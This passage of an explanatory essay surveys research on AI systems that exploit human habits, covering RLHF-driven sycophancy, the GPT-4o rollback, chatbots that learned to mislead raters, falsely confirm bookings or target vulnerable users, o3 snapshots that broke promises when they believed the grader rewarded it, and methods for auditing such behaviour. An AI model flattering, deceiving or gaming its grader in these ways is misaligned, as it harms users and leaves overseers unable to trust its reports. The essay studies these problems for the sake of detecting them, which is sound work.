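The effect on total use may be small. Even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half, and in three sets of chatbot conversations, including one from Flourish, people said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time.

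The study does not show that any of the apps learned these tactics from its users. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. A language model could also have picked up "You're leaving already?" from ordinary conversation. Most of the apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or other purchases, which gives their developers a reason to keep such replies but doesn't prove that the developers tested them. To find out, researchers would need internal records like those that came out in the Amazon case.

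### Whether motivated people can protect themselves

Some opponents of regulation argue that people who care enough can avoid dark patterns on their own. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how Matthew Kugler, Lior Strahilevitz, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra tested this with a realistic imitation of a video streaming site. More than 1,700 people signed up and made six choices about privacy, such as whether to allow personalized advertising. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time, and the other half to choose as they normally would.

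Some participants saw a version without dark patterns. Others saw less visible information, defaults that shared more data, extra clicks to choose privacy, or repeated requests to reconsider. These designs led people to give up more privacy, even when they had been told to protect it. Those instructions helped somewhat, according to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive*, but the dark patterns remained highly effective.

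This is good evidence against relying on motivation alone, though an instruction from a researcher may motivate people less than a personal reason to care. The participants were also given a goal but weren't warned about any particular trick. Someone who knows that "No, cancel" means "accept" can avoid that trap, just as a Go player who knows about the ring attack can break the ring.

But a company can always test another design. Strahilevitz is now studying whether California's rules, which he helped write, have made dark patterns less common. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the rules are working, but that companies are exploiting gaps in them and developing dark patterns the regulators didn't anticipate, much as new attackers got past KataGo's defenses.

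## Chatbots that learn to please their raters

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers, so a consistent bias in those judgments can shape a chatbot's behavior. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Researchers can study some of the ratings behind sycophancy directly and repeat the training on smaller models, whereas nobody outside the companies knows whether companion apps learned from users to object to goodbyes.

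### From a rating to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and raters choose the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely raters are to choose the higher-scoring answer.
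4. The chatbot answers many more requests. The reward model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

The reward model usually stays fixed during the last step of training, which moves the chatbot toward a best response to it. The reward model stands in for the raters, as the learner model stood in for people in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 56% of the time. A chatbot that only maximized a score based on these choices would agree every time, just as the best response to the rock-heavy player is to play paper every time. Developers usually also penalize the chatbot for drifting away from the model it started as. If that model agreed half the time, the odds of agreeing that best balance the score against the penalty are (56/44)^(1/β) to 1, where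 β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 11 to 1, so the chatbot agrees 92% of the time.

Real answers also differ in accuracy, which raters value too. When agreeing with the rater conflicts with being accurate, whether the chatbot learns to favor agreement or accuracy depends on how much raters reward each and on whether they can tell which answer is accurate.

### What raters reward

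*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 cases in which raters for Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had chosen between two answers. A language model labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. These labels predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

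Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 misconceptions. They compared its scores for a correction and for a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, which they had selected from 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

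Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and some of the false answers convinced them. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because they weren't the users who held the misconceptions.

Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

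### Answers that only look right

Raters have other habits that a chatbot can exploit, such as checking only the obvious things. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after RLHF, giving them three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

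The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on public votes comparing chatbots. In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

| Task and source of reward | Change in people's approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people approved |
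|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes between chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the reading task, they learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

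Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. But the programming reward had the evaluators' habit of shallow checking built into it, so that result mainly shows what happens when a score reflects such checking. The reading results are stronger evidence about ordinary RLHF because the reward models used for that task had learned from people's judgments. Evaluators might have caught more of the errors if given more than three minutes.

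### Other sources of sycophancy

Sycophancy could also come from earlier training. A model that imitates text in which people agree with each other may become agreeable without any ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table averages the three models' scores, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy:

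| Test | After learning to predict text | After fine-tuning on example answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates users or avoids challenging them when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

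Most of the increase in the last two tests came from the example answers. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can become sycophantic before anyone rates its answers. Ratings could still be an indirect cause, because developers often use existing models to write the example answers, and a new chatbot could imitate agreeableness that an older one learned from ratings. Comparing the stages of one model's training can't rule this out.

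In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question whether raters favor sycophancy as much as people assume, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings in five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable answers appeared where agreement was appropriate.

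When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Training a chatbot on the Chatbot Arena votes would therefore reward it much more for flattering its users.

Instructions to be kind may also make chatbots sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI grader whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played down those values. However, the researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, so kindness seems to explain only a little of the sycophancy.

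Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, without any further training.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change in training made OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

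A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer a chatbot is rewarded for. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while the same answers score 0.5 and 0.9 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and the chatbot is rewarded for flattery whenever it faces this choice.

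OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched the new version, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test and the new reward signal both measured users' approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

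OpenAI began the release on April 24, and it reached all users the next day. The new version praised people too much. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

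OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

This is the clearest case of user feedback apparently making a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, and the account comes from OpenAI, which had the records. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it gave no figures for how much sycophancy increased or how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

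### Training on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a chatbot might go to win users' approval if that were its only reward. The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. It talked with users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

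The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the chatbot highly for supporting them. It learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
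- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large. The false booking confirmations depended on users rating the chatbot before they found out there was no ticket, which is one argument for asking users to rate it again afterward.

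In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for supporting harmful plans, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to support the harmful plans of that 2% and give everyone else sound advice.

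Each conversation began with a description of the user, which portrayed vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The chatbot used these descriptions to choose which users to encourage, and it also learned to target vulnerable users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. If it couldn't tell users apart, it would have received more approval by giving everyone sound advice, because encouragement would have lost it approval from the 98% who weren't vulnerable. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't target that person in the same way.

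The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in standard safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests had barely detected the problem to begin with. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than it had before training.

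The second remedy was to have another language model judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot learned the same behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, as with KataGo's defenses, blocking one strategy made another more useful. The judge stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, so it talked more users out of traveling instead. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

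The result depends on how the researchers programmed the users, as with Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news feed, so it doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority plausibly would, but they acknowledge that users in the advice task were unrealistic. Training on real people in these situations would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

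The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, the training became unstable and the chatbot didn't become much more harmful. The experiment therefore shows a chatbot exploiting weaknesses that users already had, but provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can slowly change what people want.

### What agreement does to people

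Experiments with people have mostly tested how sycophancy affects them, using chatbots that researchers instructed to agree. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of results on personal conflicts.

Researchers measured how often 11 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

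A chatbot's endorsement of a user's behavior can be subtle. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

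A company that trained on ratings or return visits would therefore favor the agreeable chatbot. It is less clear whether its users would, on reflection, think they had lost anything, because the study measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not how the conflict turned out or whether they later regretted anything.

Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, criticized the comparison with people in a letter to *Science*, as Simanaitis (2026) reports in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng pointed out that people can be sycophantic too, and that popular online comments may not resemble what a friend would say. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect. They defended theirs as what an outsider with no stake in the conflict would say, and noted that judgments from paid online workers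 gave similar results.

A bigger problem for the experiments is that the comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so the gap between the groups combines the effect of praise with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say people often took neutral answers as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did. This isn't a direct replication, since blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, but it suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues'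 experiments may have come from the criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but spent about as much time with others. This looks like a small case of shaping, although nobody had trained the chatbot to produce these effects.

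When 500 other people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited its objective advice. We can't tell from a single vote for the better chatbot which of these qualities the person preferred.

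Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a warning that it was sycophantic, and some also read about the possible harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them.

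### Pleasing an automated grader

Programs now do much of the grading in training, for example by running tests on code. Their grading is predictable too, and a model can learn to get high grades instead of doing what its users or developers want. This is hard to detect when the program rewards what users and developers want, because a model that aims for high grades then behaves the same as one that doesn't.

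In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model gives more weight to its grader's wishes or to those of OpenAI's leaders. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI leaders who prefer double ones. For the other, they described the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is giving the grader's wishes more weight.

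The researchers applied this to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the model's choices changed much less over the run.

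In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. This time, the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
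|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Someone who tested it only in the first situation would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

The simple program that learned to play paper needed only a record of which moves had been rewarded, without any understanding of its opponent. The late snapshot seems to have learned something more general, since its behavior changed when it read about the grader's preferences, even without new rewards. A model like this might be able to exploit an unfamiliar grader as soon as it learns what that grader rewards.

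Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to favor a known authority, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to favor users, which still leaned toward the grader in three of four tests. The method also measured an average shift of 86 percentage points toward the grader's preferred coding style in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original model.

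The o3 results also extend beyond coding. In a second honesty test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, and the late snapshot's honesty again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early one's did. But the public never used these snapshots. For coding style, the increase during training was clear in short programming problems and the broken-promise task, but weaker and less certain in more realistic programming exercises and in coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma.

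## How exploitation of habits can be detected

The late o3 snapshot appeared honest until Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about its grader. A feed or shop that exploits people can also pass an ordinary test, because exploiting people can earn the same score as serving them. How well an auditor can tell the two apart depends on the auditor's access. A company's own staff can rerun a system on altered users. A regulator may get only activity logs or the finished product, and an outsider testing a chatbot may only be able to send it messages.

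### Swapping the habit

An auditor who can run the system can change a simulated person's habit, keep the person's interests the same, and see whether the system's reward changes. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a simple recommender that shows why this works. The recommender earns 1 when a user watches what it suggests and 0 otherwise. The user likes either comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. The user will watch anything that matches this taste, but also anything addictive. Two policies then earn the full reward, and only a change of user separates them:

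| Policy | Reward from a user who is tempted by addictive content | Reward from a user with the same tastes who isn't tempted |
|---|---|---|
| Match the user's taste | 1 | 1 |
| Always show addictive content | 1 | 0 |

Ward and colleagues introduce the second user to illustrate a change in the environment, but comparing the two users would also work as an audit. If a recommender showed addictive content 30% of the time and otherwise matched the user's taste, its reward would fall from 1 with the first user to 0.7 with the second. The drop measures how much of the reward depended on temptation. Højmark and colleagues' test of o3 uses the same kind of swap, as does Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering.

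A drop in reward doesn't prove harm, since even an optician would earn less if everyone saw perfectly. The auditor therefore also has to check how the simulated person fares without the system. The simulated physical therapy system would pass both checks. If its patients stopped undervaluing the future, its reward would, if anything, increase, because they would need less prompting.

The simulated person is the weak point because someone has to decide which parts of a person's behavior are habits and which reflect their interests. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't be determined from behavior alone. A simulated person also has only the habits that a programmer thought of or that a learner model learned from data.

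### Testing for incentives and intentions

An auditor who knows how a system earns its reward can look for an incentive to change people before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal definition. Let *U* be the system's reward, *o* what it observes, and *X* something it might influence, such as a reader's opinions. Let *X*ᵈ be the value *X* would have had if the system had made some other decision *d*. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on *X* if, for every optimal policy,

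E[*U*(*X*ᵈ) | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*]

The right side is the average reward when the system acts optimally. The left side is the average reward when the system acts the same way but *X* takes the value it would have had under the other decision. If the two sides differ, the system's influence on *X* affects its reward.

Suppose a feed can show political or apolitical posts. Political posts make the reader angry, and apolitical ones leave the reader calm. The chance of a click depends on both the posts and the mood:

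| Posts | Calm reader | Angry reader |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 20% | 60% |
| Apolitical | 30% | 30% |

The feed's best choice is to show political posts, which anger the reader and get a click 60% of the time. If the reader saw the same posts but had the mood that apolitical posts would have produced, the click rate would fall to 20%, so the feed has an incentive to make the reader angry. If calm readers also clicked on political posts 60% of the time, the feed would still anger people, but only as a side effect.

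Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to influence a variable *X* only if a causal diagram has a path from the system's decision through *X* to its reward. An auditor can check this without knowing any click rates, but has to know which variables affect which others. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

The definition fits shaping better than exploiting, because a feed can exploit a habit without changing it. Everitt and colleagues also define a "response incentive", which exists when every optimal policy changes its decisions in response to some variable. In Ward and colleagues' example, the recommender has no response incentive on temptation, because matching the user's taste is optimal whether or not the user is tempted. A particular recommender may still have learned to show only addictive content. An auditor who tested only the reward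 would miss this, so the auditor has to test the trained system as well.

Ward and colleagues propose a behavioral test of intent. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. One program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, it ran to the end anyway, so it had not been running to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course. An auditor could guarantee that simulated users will keep scrolling, let the feed adapt, and see whether it stops showing them posts that make them angry.

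The test can give the wrong answer when a change affects more than one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Swapping one habit for another in a chatbot's prompt carries the same risk. Outcomes can also matter in combination, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination is impractical.

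### Why a failed attack proves little

An auditor can also train an attacker against a given target, as researchers did with KataGo, to estimate how much a system could take from it. Exploitability depends on the best possible response to the target, which the attacker may not find, so its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability.

An attacker that remembers the previous round earns 0.25 points per round against a rock-paper-scissors player who repeats any winning move and otherwise plays at random. An attacker with no memory can at best break even against this player, so an auditor who trained only such attackers would find nothing to exploit.

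A longer training run, a different algorithm or a wider choice of actions may reveal a weakness that earlier attackers missed. An auditor can rule out missed weaknesses only by computing the best response exactly. Li and Huang could do this in miniature poker, but nobody can do it for a person.

The lower bound also applies only to the opponent the attacker faced. Dezfouli and colleagues' two-button adversary did better against its learner model than against real people, so a bound for people has to come from tests on people. Such a bound shows what a system could gain by exploiting people, but not whether any company's product does so.

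### Looking for drift in activity logs

Auditors who can't run the system may still get records of what users did. George and colleagues propose fitting a small recurrent network to each user's choices and watching for a change in the user's resting tendency. This is the level, called a fixed point, where the network's estimate of the user's preference would eventually settle if the user kept pressing the same button and got nothing. The audit flags users whose resting tendency drifts outside the range found in people whom nobody is steering.

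The data come from two kinds of laboratory task that Dezfouli and colleagues also used. In one, people choose between two buttons, and in the other they respond to "go" shapes but not "no-go" shapes. In the two-button task, the adversary moved the resting tendency from −0.24 to +1.11. If these figures are log-odds, as the units suggest, the chance of choosing one of the buttons rose from about 44% to 75%. George and colleagues found no significant shift in the fixed points for rewarded presses. This fits the tactic Dezfouli and colleagues described, in which the adversary kept people pressing the target while rewarding it less often. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for no-go shapes also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32.

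George and colleagues also report that a person's baseline predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation between people. The 36% of people they classed as resistant had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. If susceptibility means the shift from that same baseline, some of the correlation could be an artifact, because someone whose baseline was measured too low by chance will tend to score higher later even if nothing has happened to them.

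George and colleagues suggest that the method could raise an alarm before steering visibly affects behavior. Because the network learns only from behavior, this can mean at most that it would detect a change earlier than simpler measures, such as a count of button presses. A convincing test would also need records of the same people before and during steering, but in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, the learner models were trained on the choices of different people from those who faced the adversaries.

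Products would be much harder to audit this way. Recurrent networks have mostly modeled simple decisions such as choosing between two buttons, as Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) note in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*. In that task, the experimenter knows when a person received a reward. A feed's log records that someone watched a video, but not whether they were glad they did. Most users have also had the product for years, so the auditor may have no record of how they behaved before it influenced them. People's habits also change for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a new baby or a football season.

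False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose an audit flags any user outside the range that covers 95% of unsteered people. Among a million users, of whom 20,000 are being steered, it would wrongly flag about 49,000. Even if it caught every steered user, only 29% of the alarms would be correct. The overall share of flagged users would rise from 5% to 6.9%, which is easy to measure in a million people, but an ordinary event such as the start of the football season might cause a similar rise. Drift also indicates only influence, not exploitation, since someone whose therapy was working would drift too.

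### Choices that conflict with preferences

An auditor who can't obtain a company's logs can copy its screen and test the copy on volunteers. Luguri and Strahilevitz did this with their identity theft protection plan, but their experiment couldn't show how many of the extra sign-ups came from people who wanted the plan. *The transaction test* (Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that compares people's choices with what they value.

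In the test, researchers first measure how much a feature is worth to each person. Each person then chooses between two versions of a product, one with the feature and one without, at different prices. If someone values data protection at €4 and it costs an extra €1.50, choosing the cheaper version is inconsistent with their own valuation. A design fails the test if it makes such inconsistent choices more common than a plain design does.

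In the first study, 7,430 people in six European countries said how much they would pay for data protection, among other features. They then chose between two entertainment packages, one with data protection and one without. The difference in price was €2.50 less than each person had said the protection was worth, so the protected package was always the better choice. People earned ten times as much if they chose in line with their valuation as if they chose against it. Among those given a reason to take their time, 38% chose against their valuation with a plain design and 47% with a dark pattern. Hiding the data terms behind three dots had the largest effect, about 12 percentage points. Asking people to confirm their choice had no significant effect.

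In the second study, Bogliacino and colleagues assigned the valuations to 409 people instead of asking for them, and paid each person the value of the chosen package minus its price:

| Design | Share who chose the worse package | Average earnings in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36% | 4.1 |
| Data terms hidden behind three dots | 79% | 2.9 |
| Eye-catching label and button on the worse package | 53% | 3.5 |
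| Eye-catching label and button on the better package | 21% | About the same as plain |

The last two designs use the same technique, but one leads people to better choices and the other to worse ones. An experiment that measured only whether a design changes behavior would flag both, while the transaction test flags only the second. The transaction test is close to the test for exploitation suggested at the start, which judges a loss by the person's own considered standard.

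More than a third of people chose inconsistently even with the plain design. Some may have misunderstood the task or valued data protection less than they said. These errors should be equally common in each randomly assigned group, so the difference between designs is more reliable than either group's rate alone. The second study avoids doubts about stated valuations by giving people a goal, but it therefore tests only whether they can pursue an assigned goal.

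The method also requires that people can put a price on the feature and that their preferences don't change. Bogliacino and colleagues acknowledge that a design that changed what people want would bias the result. The method would be hard to apply to a feed, where posts have no prices and may change the reader's tastes.

### Questioning a chatbot

Outsiders can often test a commercial chatbot only by sending prompts and reading the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies this way, using 660 prompts in six categories, some written by hand and others generated by language models. Three of these models also judged whether each reply contained a dark pattern.

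To check the judges, three people labeled 1,680 of the conversations. The table shows how well each AI judge agreed with the people, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce:

| Category | What counts as a dark pattern | Average rate | Agreement with people (range across judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favoring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
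| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing a user's beliefs with even slight dishonesty | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while rewording it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |

Sneaking, the most common pattern, had some of the lowest agreement between judges and people, so its 79% rate is doubtful. Simple agreement rates can hide this problem. The judge with a kappa of 0.27 for sycophancy still gave the same answer as people 89% of the time, because a judge that almost always answers "no" will usually be right about something rare. One judge, a Gemini model, also rated brand bias in replies from Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did.

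The prompts were written to provoke dark patterns, so the rates don't show how often people encounter them in ordinary use. In a typical prompt for user retention, someone who has had a terrible day asks the chatbot to be a friend. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their products.

DarkBench also can't show whether a reply exploits anyone, because it examines one reply at a time and doesn't measure what the user does next or whether the chatbot treats some users differently. An auditor who can only send prompts could test for different treatment by sending the same question from a user described as skeptical and from one described as easily persuaded, then comparing the advice. If the chatbot has memory, the auditor might first need to build up a history for each invented user.

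### What users notice

People miss many dark patterns, so user complaints alone won't reveal them all. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one to the same request, and asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one people recognized unrequested product recommendations, but only 19 recognized needlessly long answers and 17 recognized excessive flattery.

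Shi and colleagues report two overall recognition rates that don't match. One is 83% of all cases, and the other is an average of about 7.5 of 11 patterns per person, or 68%. The lower figure fits the rest of the data better. The study gives no separate counts for five of the patterns, and the 83% figure could be right only if nearly everyone recognized all five. But in one of those five, a chatbot praised someone for stopping their medication, and several participants accepted the praise as natural, including one who called it "heart-warming."

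People noticed replies that broke an obvious rule, such as a chatbot posing as a licensed counselor, or that wasted their time. They tended to miss manipulation that resembled ordinary politeness. How much they thought they knew about AI was not clearly related to how many patterns they recognized.

People probably recognize manipulation less often in everyday use than these participants did, because the participants had a neutral reply for comparison and a researcher asking about manipulation. They were also all under 30, and many studied computing or related subjects. An auditor who relied on complaints would hear about clumsy tactics but miss many pleasant ones.

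### How averages hide targeted users

All of these methods can fail if a system exploits only a few people. Suppose a chatbot targets 2% of its users, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. The chance that a random sample of *n* users contains none of them is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 55% for a sample of 30 and 13% for a sample of 100. An auditor needs to sample 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one, and still has to notice that this user's conversations are different.

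Larger samples don't help if the auditor looks only at the average. Suppose a new version of a product makes 98% of users better off by 1 point and the other 2% worse off by 20. The average rises by 0.58 points, so the new version would look like an improvement in an A/B test. Averaging over content can also hide harm. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but disliked the political ones.

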